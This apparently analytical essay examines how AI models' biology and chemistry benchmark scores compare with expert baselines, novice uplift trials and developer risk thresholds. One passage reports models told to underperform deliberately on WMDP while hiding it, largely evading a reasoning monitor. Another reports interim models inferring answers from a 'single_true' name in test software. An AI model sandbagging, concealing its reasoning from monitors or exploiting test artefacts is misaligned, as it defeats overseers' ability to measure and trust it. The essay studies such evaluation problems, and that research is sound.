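The newer chemistry benchmarks cover ordinary science, and some of their human baselines are considerably better than WMDP's. *ChemExplain* (2026) tests whether models can explain chemical findings from published papers, using text and images. Eight chemistry experts answered 600 of its multiple-choice questions without seeing the papers and averaged 73.3%.

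Because all eight experts answered the same questions, readers can also use their results to check the answer key. At least five of the eight chose the keyed answer on 94% of the questions. On the 414 questions that two or three experts got wrong, those experts usually chose different wrong options. They would have tended to choose the same option if the key were wrong or a second option were equally good. Most chemistry and biology benchmarks have much weaker evidence that their answer keys are sound.

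If each of the eight chemists had been right 73.3% of the time and their errors had been independent, at least five would have been right on about 86% of the questions. The actual figure was 94%, which suggests that they tended to miss different questions, as one would expect from chemists with different specialisms. One of them scored 94.1% within his own domain, so a baseline from matched specialists, like SecureBio's, could be some 20 points higher than the 73.3% average.

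A model's standing relative to experts depends on which of these scores the reader uses. *ChemExplain* reports 140 errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 125 of them on questions that at least five experts answered correctly. If these are all the errors it made on the 600 questions, it scored about 77%. That would put it slightly above the average expert but well below the panel's majority answer, which would have corrected most of its errors.

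People outscored all ten models tested on ChemInsight. Hu and colleagues wrote its 203 open-ended questions, which are mostly in organic chemistry and require several steps of reasoning. People they describe as human experts earned 36.3% of the marks. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, earned 27.8%, and GPT-5 earned 21.5%.

This gap may understate how far the models are from expert level. Hu and colleagues define domain experts as chemistry majors at top universities, but in one of the sample reports in the STREAM standard, science undergraduates are the novices. Organic chemists with PhDs might well have scored above 36.3%.

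The other is the form of the answers. Many questions ask for a molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes chemical structures as a line of text. Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, is CC(=O)O. Adding a C to the end gives CC(=O)OC, which is methyl acetate, a solvent. A program grades these questions and accepts only a structure that exactly matches the key, so a model that works out the right product but writes it down incorrectly gets no credit.

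Models are bad at writing SMILES even when the task requires no reasoning. On a separate set of simple questions, they converted a compound's common name into correct SMILES only 29% to 57% of the time, while the reasoning models got about 90% on simple questions about chemical properties. Hu and colleagues note that human experts and drawing software can do such conversions almost perfectly.

This probably accounts for much of the models' low total. Questions that involve generating a structure carry 172 of the 262 marks. GPT-5 earned about 8% of those marks and, by subtraction, about 48% of the rest. Gemini 3 Pro earned about 20% and 42%, respectively. Without people's scores on each kind of question, nobody can tell whether people beat the models on both. They may have been ahead only on the structure questions, particularly if they could draw the structure and have software convert it.

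Hu and colleagues don't describe how they tested the people, so readers can't settle this. It's also unclear whether the people's written answers were marked by the same strict rules as the models'. The grading model is instructed to give no marks to an answer that brings in a concept missing from both the question and the key, even a chemically correct one. Models that write long explanations could lose marks this way when a chemist who wrote one sentence would not.

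*SciPredict* (2026) has a better-described human baseline, although only part of it concerns chemistry. It asks people and models to predict the results of experiments in biology, chemistry and physics. The human participants did not help write the test, and each received tasks from their own area. They answered each question, explained their reasoning and stated their confidence, then answered again with background information on the task, as in the models' test. About three-quarters had doctorates and a third specialised in chemistry. The published percentages are consistent with a group of 39, which would include 13 chemists. If individual scores had a spread of 15 points, as in the TroubleshootingBench example, the average for 13 people would be uncertain by about nine points either way, so the comparison could reveal only a large gap between models and chemists.

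## The case that expert-level answers say little about real-world risk, and the trials that test it

Testing more chemists would make such comparisons more precise, but it wouldn't address the more basic objection that laboratory work requires more than answering questions. A model could beat a perfectly measured expert baseline and still be of little help to a beginner in the lab.

### What the questions leave out

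Ho and Berg's doubts about inferring risk from good benchmark scores were a problem for the leading developers in June 2025, because benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's reported tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Some benchmark questions don't closely resemble the problems people face in a laboratory. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct version of a ProtocolQA protocol. Many of the WMDP questions also reminded them of a science quiz.

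Better questions would only partly help, because an attacker needs more than knowledge. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) describes a chain that runs from a harmful intention through planning and laboratory work to the release of an agent. Information mostly helps near the start. The later stages require equipment, materials and trained people, and failure at any stage stops the attack.

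Suppose a harmless but difficult project has four stages, and a beginner has an independent 20% chance of getting through each. The chance of finishing is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If a model raised the chance at one stage to 80%, the chance of finishing would rise to 0.64%. A sceptic would say that this is still tiny, while someone more worried would say that it has quadrupled, which matters if many people try.

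Sceptics can also object to comparing models with experts at all. A chemist who correctly explains why spinach pigments failed to separate on a plate has probably run many plates, so she can put a small, neat spot on the silica without scratching it, and she would notice if the spot had smeared. Among people, these abilities usually come together. A language model learned the same answer from text, so an equal score isn't evidence that it could guide a beginner who doesn't know what a smeared spot looks like. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the research nonprofit Active Site of its own laboratory trial, compares this to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't necessarily predict how well someone drives.

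Placing the spot neatly takes somatic tacit knowledge, which people acquire through hands-on practice. Ho and Berg note that multiple-choice tests generally don't measure this knowledge, and that developers' tests barely cover access to laboratories either. Virologists they quote say the facilities for making synthetic viruses are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

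Laboratory work also takes repeated attempts. A troubleshooting question describes one failure, and the test-taker answers it once. In a laboratory, the same person would have to act on the answer, perhaps wait days for the result, and then deal with whatever went wrong next.

### Replies to the sceptics

People can put some tacit knowledge into words, which weakens the argument based on it. The virologists who wrote the Virology Capabilities Test did this when they turned problems from their own laboratories into questions. Ho and Berg therefore think high scores on such tests should carry some weight even with people who see tacit knowledge as the main barrier. They add that expert virologists don't seem to treat manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others.

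Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills. If they are right, inexperience does little to prevent misuse. They and their co-authors at SecureBio have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but people who learned the basics long ago may have forgotten how hard they were, so it helps to check the claim against what beginners can do.

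The objection about infrastructure has a similar reply. Many people already have access to suitable laboratories, legally or not. A model's advice would matter most to someone who has a laboratory and lacks only the knowledge. The 30,000 figure counts people who have both, so we can't use it to work out how many have only the laboratory.

Peppin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the available evidence didn't support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons. They wrote before SecureBio published its comparison of models with virologists, and several of them worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral. Ho and Berg wrote after the comparison was published. They accepted much of the sceptics' case but still largely supported Anthropic's precautions. They thought that the tests cover a decent part of the path to a weapon and that models now do well on them. The sceptics give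 good reasons not to infer danger from a high score, but these reasons aren't evidence that a model is safe.

### Comparing models with people, and people with people

Both sides want better evidence about what people can do with models. An expert baseline can't supply it, because it compares a model's performance with people's. An uplift trial compares people who have a model with similar people who don't.

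The two comparisons can give very different pictures of the same test. On the virology test, o3 scored 43.8% and virologists 22.1%, so the model was about 22 points ahead. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 27.7% with several models, including o3, and 5.1% with web search alone. Their uplift was also about 22 points, but they scored only slightly higher than the virologists and much lower than o3.

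A model could outscore every expert and provide no uplift, because beginners might ask it the wrong questions or be able to find the same answers online. A model that scored below the experts could still provide a lot of uplift to people who would otherwise score close to zero.

Uplift ratios also need care because they depend on the baseline score. The same ten-point gain is a threefold uplift from a baseline of 5% but only 1.2-fold from 50%. Ho and Berg found a puzzling example in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, where the threshold for one trial was fivefold uplift and the group with only the internet scored 25%. Fivefold uplift would have required a score of 125%, which is impossible if the scale stopped at 100%, and Anthropic didn't say whether it did.

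Peppin and colleagues reviewed four early studies in which people used models to gather information or write plans. One had no control group, so it couldn't measure uplift. RAND, a research organisation, tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, and neither found a statistically significant benefit over using the internet alone. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave few details. None of the four studies involved laboratory work, and models have improved greatly since.

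### Novices answering questions at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices with the stronger models of 2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The ten without a science background answered questions from six benchmarks, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only web search. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program. Each usually did one long coding task, with or without models.

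Across all the tasks, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is closer to 3.4. Even the lower end of the odds ratio's 95% interval, 2.63, is a large benefit.

Novices using models outscored the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The experts had answered in the same format as the novices, under the conditions SecureBio set for its virologists.

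| Benchmark | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% | 43.8% (o3, full test) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | not compared | 60.5% (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | not compared | 21.1% (best) |

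The comparison with experts is less controlled than the one between novices with and without models, partly because the novices could take longer over each question than the experts. Most of the ten participants who took the question-and-answer tests were paid staff working on site, and some participants in the study already had experience testing or prompting language models, so a typical beginner might have benefited less from the same models.

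Even these novices often did worse than the models alone. On the molecular biology test, they could have almost doubled their score by copying the best model's answers. About 83% of participants with access to models tried to verify what the models told them, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. People who can't judge an answer may reject a correct one. Refusals probably explain little of the shortfall, since almost 90% of participants gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

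Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, was the main exception, because novices with models scored higher on it than any model alone. But a few participants found that questions from it were online in full, and Zhang and colleagues stopped using it early. Some of the novices' advantage could therefore have come from the leak.

Models made no clear difference on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53% with them and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the paper the task was based on, and they suspect that this removed most of the benefit of using a model. If they are right, much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from models helping novices find the right information.

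The study also gives a reason to expect less uplift in a laboratory. When novices using models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. A confident mistake that loses one question on a written test could waste a week of work in a laboratory.

### Biologists and AI agents writing code

Some newer benchmarks test models on completing tasks instead of answering questions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared biologists with AI agents, which are models that can run software and check their own work, on three tasks done by writing code. In one, the test-taker programs a robot to move liquids between small containers.

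The experts had PhDs in relevant fields or equivalent industry experience, along with at least a year of molecular biology and two years of programming in Python. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. They earned $200 for each task they finished. If they used all five hours, that came to $40 an hour, a fifth of the rate in the STREAM standard's sample report.

Liu and colleagues report that every agent they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. On the robot task, nine experts averaged 20%, while the eight agents scored between 51% and 100%.

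This result is weaker than it sounds. On a task about designing DNA fragments, twelve experts averaged 33%. The published average and percentile ranks fit only one pattern, in which one expert scored 100%, four scored about 75%, and seven scored zero or very close to it. The median was therefore about zero, so an agent could beat it by getting almost anything right. Three of the eight agents scored 70% to 75%, but they did not outscore any of the five experts who had succeeded. On the remaining task, four agents refused all or nearly all attempts, so the claim about "every agent" covers only the other four.

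The seven qualified biologists probably knew more about designing DNA fragments than their low scores suggest. Liu and colleagues think the focus on programming may have held them back. Biologists normally do this job with dedicated design software or by hand, not by writing a script. The testers corrected simple slips such as bad indentation before scoring, but the experts still lost marks for faulty program logic as well as for mistakes in biology. Their scores therefore depend partly on programming skill, and they may do the job much better at work.

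Novices also benefited from the models' programming ability. The science and engineering graduates in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 78% with models and 17% without on what appears to be the same task. With models, they scored far above the experts' 33%. The models helped with the task as set, but this doesn't show that the graduates would beat a biologist who was free to use ordinary tools.

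Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote programs for a robot to join pieces of DNA from a commercial kit, and this worked in all three attempts. A person told the model where the materials were and passed on error messages until the program ran. The model did better than it had in simulation, apparently because it didn't always check its own work in the simulated task.

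The three runs are evidence that models can do more than produce plausible text. The robot did the pipetting, so this step took less manual skill than usual. But the task was routine, the manufacturer's instructions were available, and nobody tried it without the model for comparison, so the runs don't measure uplift.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest uplift trial in a laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

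Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. They worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and participants had to work out which materials they needed. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself. Together they represented the skills needed to make a virus from scratch. Active Site reports the success rate for each task.

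| Task | With models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main result, 5.2% against 6.6%, comes from four people who finished with models and five who finished without them. One more finisher with models and one fewer without would have reversed the order. The trial therefore provides no evidence that models reduced the success rate, and only weak evidence that they didn't raise it.

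Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. With so few successes, the trial could easily miss a real benefit. It would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models had doubled the odds of finishing, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The researchers later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models could have slightly reduced success or more than doubled it, but a fivefold benefit is very unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

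Participants with models also got further. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had the higher completion rate on 21. These results aren't independent, because a person has to complete one step to reach the next, so an early lead carries over to later steps. Still, participants with models who succeeded at growing cells generally needed fewer attempts, and the group as a whole succeeded about six days sooner. Given more than eight weeks, someone with this kind of lead might finish a task.

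### What each side makes of the trial

Sceptics see the trial as a clear case of benchmark scores overstating how much models help in practice. Participants in the model group could use o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own fields, but they had no more success on the full sequence than the group without models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without came to think a model would have helped them more.

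The results fit the sceptics' conclusion better than their explanation, which is that novices lack tacit knowledge. Growing cells was the task expected to depend on such knowledge, including sterile technique, yet 55% of novices learned to do it with only the internet. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that inexperience is a weaker barrier than people assume. Joining DNA was much harder, and the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for it. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

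Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a similar view with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND after going through participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of tacit knowledge wasn't the only obstacle. Better models could therefore make a big difference if bad advice was a large part of the problem, though they might make little difference if the whole problem was hand skills.

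People who worry about models can also point out that the participants didn't use them very well. Forty per cent never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is often the easiest way to describe a failed experiment. However, participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so using the models more might not have been enough unless participants also used them better.

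*LLM Novice Uplift* and the laboratory trial used models of about the same generation, so their results can be roughly compared. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold on computer-based tasks, while success rose about 1.4-fold in the laboratory. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes this difference as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital than for physical work.

The contrast comes partly from different starting points. Novices without models scored about 5% on the computer tasks, which left room for a large ratio, whereas 55% succeeded at growing cells without models, so uplift on that task could not have exceeded 1.8-fold. A high starting point doesn't explain the result for joining DNA, where only 18% succeeded without models and the group with models did no better. The participants also differed, and some in the computer study were already used to working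 with models.

Before Hong and colleagues' trial, Ho and Berg had warned that laboratory trials may overestimate uplift if they provide a laboratory that an attacker would have to build, and underestimate it if participants have less time and motivation than an attacker. Both warnings apply to this trial. It left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues don't think its result should be used as a worst-case estimate.

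Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that the result surprised most specialists and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much the models would help.

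### Laboratory trials with newer models

No randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026. Cost is one reason. METR puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, between the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Righetti considers the shortage of people who can run such trials a bigger obstacle. The 2025 trial took a team of four more than a year, and developers launched four new leading models while the trial itself was under way.

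For now, the evidence about newer models comes mainly from tests of the models alone. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models give more accurate advice than the models in the trial, including on which DNA fragments to use. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score 55% to 61% on the virology test, up from o3's 43.8%. These results are a good reason not to treat the 1.4-fold estimate as current, but they can't replace it because they don't show whether a beginner would ask the right question or follow the advice correctly.

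Developers are also trying to make their tests more like ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because existing benchmarks often use charts and images selected for scientific papers, and may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. Sceptics make a similar complaint. The new benchmark still doesn't test what a person can do with an agent's help.

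Even a large uplift in a future trial wouldn't imply an equal increase in risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

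## What to compare with once models pass the experts

Uplift trials are too slow to run on every new model, so developers still rely heavily on benchmark scores. On several biology tests, however, models all beat the expert baseline, so it no longer helps tell them apart. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection compared its Beam model with twelve other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All thirteen scored between 48.3% and 61% on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The median expert scored below 31%.

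### Current models against the experts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a stronger model, released in September. OpenAI ran four tests of the laboratory knowledge a novice would need, and used expert scores to set an "indicative threshold" for each.

Astra's results depend partly on how OpenAI scores refusals. OpenAI trains the model to turn down some questions about dangerous biology, so it can lose marks on questions it could have answered. OpenAI therefore reports one score that counts refusals as wrong and another that counts them as right. A third score, which leaves out the refused questions, can be calculated from these two.

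| Test | Threshold from experts | Astra, refusals wrong | Astra, refusals left out | Astra, refusals right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Gryphon tacit-knowledge test | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

How refusals are scored changes the result only on the Gryphon test. Astra's scores are consistent with 38 right answers and 16 refusals on the test's 60 questions. To reach the threshold, it would have needed to answer 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. It probably could have, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, unless the refused questions were much harder. OpenAI counts the test as passed, which puts Astra above the threshold on three of the four tests.

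Astra scores well above the 31% reference for virology, which is harder to beat than the 22.1% average that OpenAI used before. The 31% is OpenAI's estimate of the 80th percentile, rounded up from the 30.8% scored at the 78th percentile of the 36 virologists in SecureBio's baseline.

### GPT-5.5's two results

Astra is not the only model to fall short on ProtocolQA. In April 2026 two organisations tested GPT-5.5 and formed very different impressions of it. SecureBio found that a pre-release version scored 52.0% on its virology test, higher than every expert. Only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done that. GPT-5.5 also beat all the experts in molecular biology (56.2%) and on human pathogens (64.7%). On World-Class Biology it scored 53.2% and beat every expert except one, who had answered just two questions.

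OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 and every model it was compared with scored below the 54% consensus baseline on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA.

Part of the explanation may be that SecureBio compared the model with individuals, while OpenAI described its 54% as a consensus of several experts. But this can't explain everything. The median scientist scored 42% on open-ended ProtocolQA, and even Astra, a later model, scored 41.4% with refusals counted as wrong, a difference of less than one question out of 108. So one of the strongest models available is about level with a typical scientist on ProtocolQA, while an older model beat all 36 virologists on the virology test.

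The open-ended format doesn't explain it either, since World-Class Biology and TroubleshootingBench also require written answers. The questions may matter more. ProtocolQA uses common published protocols, which many laboratory scientists will have met in some form. SecureBio's questions come from narrow specialities, where a model trained on the whole literature has fewer gaps than even a good virologist. Alternatively, ProtocolQA's answer key may count so many reasonable fixes as wrong that neither humans nor models can score much above 54%. Marking a sample of the rejected answers by hand would help to settle this.

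Without misreporting its results, a developer could call GPT-5.5 superhuman at practical biology if it ran only SecureBio's tests, or roughly average for a PhD scientist, or worse, if it ran only ProtocolQA.

The ProtocolQA result is reassuring only if the models performed as well as they could. OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on purpose on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazard-related knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to hide what they were doing, a monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Astra was following instructions, and there is no sign that it held back on ProtocolQA. Still, a score below the experts' is now somewhat weaker evidence of inability than it was for models that couldn't hide deliberate failure.

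### The best expert, or several together

If models beat the average expert, an obvious next step is to compare them with the best one. SecureBio in effect does this when it reports that a model has outscored every expert.

The top score in a group depends partly on luck. Suppose 36 virologists are equally good, each with a 22% chance of getting any question right, and each answers ten questions. The chance that at least one of them scores 50% or more is 83%. The top score tends to be higher when each person answers fewer questions, so we learn almost nothing from the score of the expert who answered two questions on World-Class Biology.

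The top score also depends on how many people take the test. A random group of 36 has about a 70% chance of including nobody from the top 1% of the profession. Beating all 36 is strong evidence that a model outscores most virologists working alone, but weak evidence that it outscores the best virologist in the world.

A group's pooled answers are harder to beat than a single expert's. OpenAI now says its consensus baseline for the Gryphon test is the experts' most common answer to each question. The 80% score therefore comes from a vote, and a team that could discuss the questions might have scored higher.

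A baseline's label matters as well as its value. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI calls the 54% on ProtocolQA a consensus baseline, but in the Astra card it calls the same figure the 80th percentile of individual scores. About four of the 19 scientists scored 54% or more if it is the 80th percentile, but perhaps none did if it is the pooled score. Both descriptions could be correct, but one is probably wrong. Until OpenAI clarifies this, readers can't tell whether Astra has fallen short of a good individual or of a group.

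### Thresholds chosen by a panel

Experts can also judge what score would be worrying, without taking the test themselves. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, illustrates this with an invented panel of eight: four senior academics, two people with experience in biodefence and two specialists in testing models. In a modified Delphi process, the members give their judgements, see what the others think and revise their views over three rounds. They agree that a score of 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and that anything higher is highly concerning, because such a model might know enough to guide a moderately sophisticated person through the hardest technical steps.

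One advantage of this approach over a human score is that the panel can assess the risk directly. A score of 65% might be worrying even if every expert gets 80%, or harmless even if every expert gets 30%. But the panel is estimating a relationship that nobody has observed. No trial has compared what people achieve with a model that scores 45% and with one that scores 65%, so agreement after three rounds may show only that the members have persuaded each other. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe the main uncertainties in any such comparison.

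OpenAI has begun to rely on expert surveys for its "Critical" level, which covers models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or do all the engineering without human help. In one of its new tests, the model receives laboratory measurements for about half of 411 variants of a well-studied human protein, each with a single change, and must predict them for the rest. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average every time. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40 and Sol scored 0.30.

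OpenAI admits that setting this threshold was difficult and expects to revise its methods. It says it asked the 14 experts about the threshold but doesn't mention asking them to attempt the task. Even a few expert attempts would help. If biochemists with the same data and software typically reached 0.35, Astra's 0.40 would already be better than their scores, and a threshold of 0.60 would be far above expert level. If they typically reached 0.70, Astra's score would be much more reassuring.

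### A threshold that guessing could pass

Developers can also set thresholds by their own reasoning, but this can go wrong, as it did with OpenAI's threshold for its protein-binding test. The test shows the model five candidate proteins designed to bind to the same site on a target. Only one actually binds, but the model isn't told how many do.

The GPT-5.5 card proposed 50% as the threshold for concern. OpenAI argued that experiments are slow and costly and that errors compound from one step to the next, so a model would make a real difference only if it succeeded fairly often at each step. That is a good argument for a high threshold, but it doesn't justify choosing 50% over 40% or 70%. The later Astra card described a threshold of 30%, based on a survey of 20 experts and the judgement of OpenAI's own specialists.

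Neither number means much without the chance level. If there is exactly one binder, a model that picks one option at random will be right 20% of the time. OpenAI reported the April results as "pass@4", which normally means a problem counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds. Four independent random picks would then solve 59% of the problems (1 − 0.8⁴), so random guessing would pass the 50% threshold.

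GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and Astra scored 0.0%, far below what a guesser who knew the number of binders would get. These scores may therefore reflect how the models dealt with not knowing that number more than their ability in biochemistry. OpenAI later noticed that some interim versions of its models had worked out the number from a name in the test's software that contained the phrase "single_true". It has now retired the test, partly for this reason. The weakness would have been easier to spot if OpenAI had reported a guessing baseline next to the threshold.

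### Existing software

For some tasks in biology, the natural comparison is with a program rather than a person. OpenAI used to have its models design DNA sequences that particular proteins would bind strongly, and compared them with designs from Ledidi, a free program. A model that only matches Ledidi gives a would-be attacker nothing new, so OpenAI set its threshold for concern at a win rate of 80% in April and 90% in the Astra card. GPT-5.5 won about 14% of the comparisons and Astra about 11%, so raising the threshold did not change the result for either model.

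Software is a convenient reference. It costs little to run, isn't affected by boredom, and gives other researchers the same baseline if they use the same version. But it exists only for narrow computational tasks, so it can't provide a baseline for working out why a student's gel failed. A model scoring below a program is also little reassurance if the model can run that program itself, as an AI agent with a computer could, in principle, do with Ledidi.

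Some software baselines are also easy to beat. In another of OpenAI's tests, a model predicts how well variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble. The score measures how closely the predicted ranking matches the real one, with 1 for a perfect match. A simple baseline built on ESM-2, a freely available protein model, scores 0.288. Astra scores 0.528, far above that baseline but below the expert-informed threshold of 0.600. Astra also had 5,000 labelled examples to learn from and ESM's own numerical descriptions of the proteins, so a standard statistical program trained on the same material would probably be a fairer comparison.

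How testers score the designs can also be a problem. In the Ledidi comparison, a third program predicted how strongly each sequence would bind, and nobody checked the predictions in a laboratory. A model could raise its score by learning that program's mistakes. OpenAI gave this as its reason for dropping the test. Its new tests use unpublished results from real experiments.

### Earlier models and the ratchet

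The easiest comparison is with the previous model, but it risks the "ratcheting" that McCaslin and colleagues warn about, in which a series of small increases hides a high absolute level.

The design of one of OpenAI's tests in April had this weakness. To estimate how much risk GPT-5.5 added, OpenAI compared the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on a set of biochemistry questions. It had decided beforehand that an increase of 30% would call for further investigation. GPT-5.4 scored 31.0%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3%, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.3%.

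OpenAI subtracts one score from the other, so the 30% limit evidently means percentage points. Under that rule, successive models could score 31%, 60%, 89% and 100% without setting off an investigation. If OpenAI had meant a relative increase, GPT-5.5 Pro's rise of 27% would have come close to the limit.

The latest results from SecureBio show the same effect without any threshold. Astra did about as well as Sol on the human-pathogen test (65.9% against 66.5%) and worse on World-Class Biology (61.6% against 67.6%). Astra looks like a small step backwards if Sol is the only comparison, but both models scored more than twice as high as the median expert on the first test and more than four times the experts' average on the second.

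Reflection makes a version of this comparison with a whole class of models. It rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", which means that Beam doesn't materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. A sensible argument for this is that nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a new one that is no more capable gives an attacker little that they couldn't already get.

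But the next developer can make the same argument and add Beam to the list of comparable models. Beam scored highest of the thirteen models on the human-pathogen test, though only by a fraction of a point. In chemistry, the *Beam Model Technical Report* calls Beam's 62.4% on WMDP "limited" capability because the other open models scored up to 78.2%.

Even a trial with people can have this problem. Reflection gave ten novices Beam and ten others Kimi K3, a rival open model, and asked them to write a laboratory plan in five hours. Seventeen of the twenty scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. That may well be true, but the trial can only compare Beam with Kimi K3, because nobody in it worked without a model.

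A fixed reference avoids most of the ratchet, and it doesn't have to be human. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared GPT-5.5 with a version of the older GPT-5 trained not to refuse requests, and found no broad increase in biological capabilities relevant to national security. If testers keep using the same old model as their reference, they will be able to see small gains add up. They still need to interpret the old model's score, because if GPT-5 was already dangerous, finding no broad increase doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is safe.

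### Whether to keep a baseline that every model beats

Weaker models have already far outscored the experts on the human-pathogen test, so a developer testing a new model on it could reasonably use the exemption in STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) and leave out the human baseline.

The case for dropping the baseline is that it was there to show whether a model might be able to replace the expert adviser a novice lacks, and on this test the answer has been yes for some time. A baseline of 31% can't help anyone decide whether a model with 61% needs stronger safeguards than one with 48%. OpenAI is considering going further and retiring the Gryphon test and TroubleshootingBench entirely, because models may have saturated them. Its checks on help for novices would then rely on the virology test, which Astra passes easily, and ProtocolQA, which it doesn't.

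However, an old baseline is easy to keep reporting, and it is one of the few protections against the ratchet. Reflection's results show that Beam narrowly came first among thirteen similar models. Including the median expert's score of 31% also shows readers that the weakest of those models scored 17 points above the median expert. That seems a good enough reason to keep reporting the figure, even if developers stop basing decisions on it.

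Writing harder questions and testing new experts on them is the most direct way to get an informative baseline back. SecureBio has tried this with World-Class Biology, whose 96 questions draw on knowledge that it thinks only a handful of specialists have. Biologists with PhDs averaged less than 14%, and models still beat them by a wide margin. Beam scored 37.9% and ranked only eighth among the thirteen open models. Harder questions also make the baseline harder to interpret. If only a handful of people know the answers, the average PhD biologist is the wrong comparison, and the right specialists are very hard to recruit in useful numbers.

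Scientists' finished work can serve as a reference once models outscore them on tests. SecureBio has a test in which an AI agent tries to rebuild biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, up from 69% for Sol. This test compares the agent with what research teams achieved over a whole project, rather than with what one person can remember in half an hour. However, the agent has the paper to follow, so it is reproducing a successful model rather than developing one itself.

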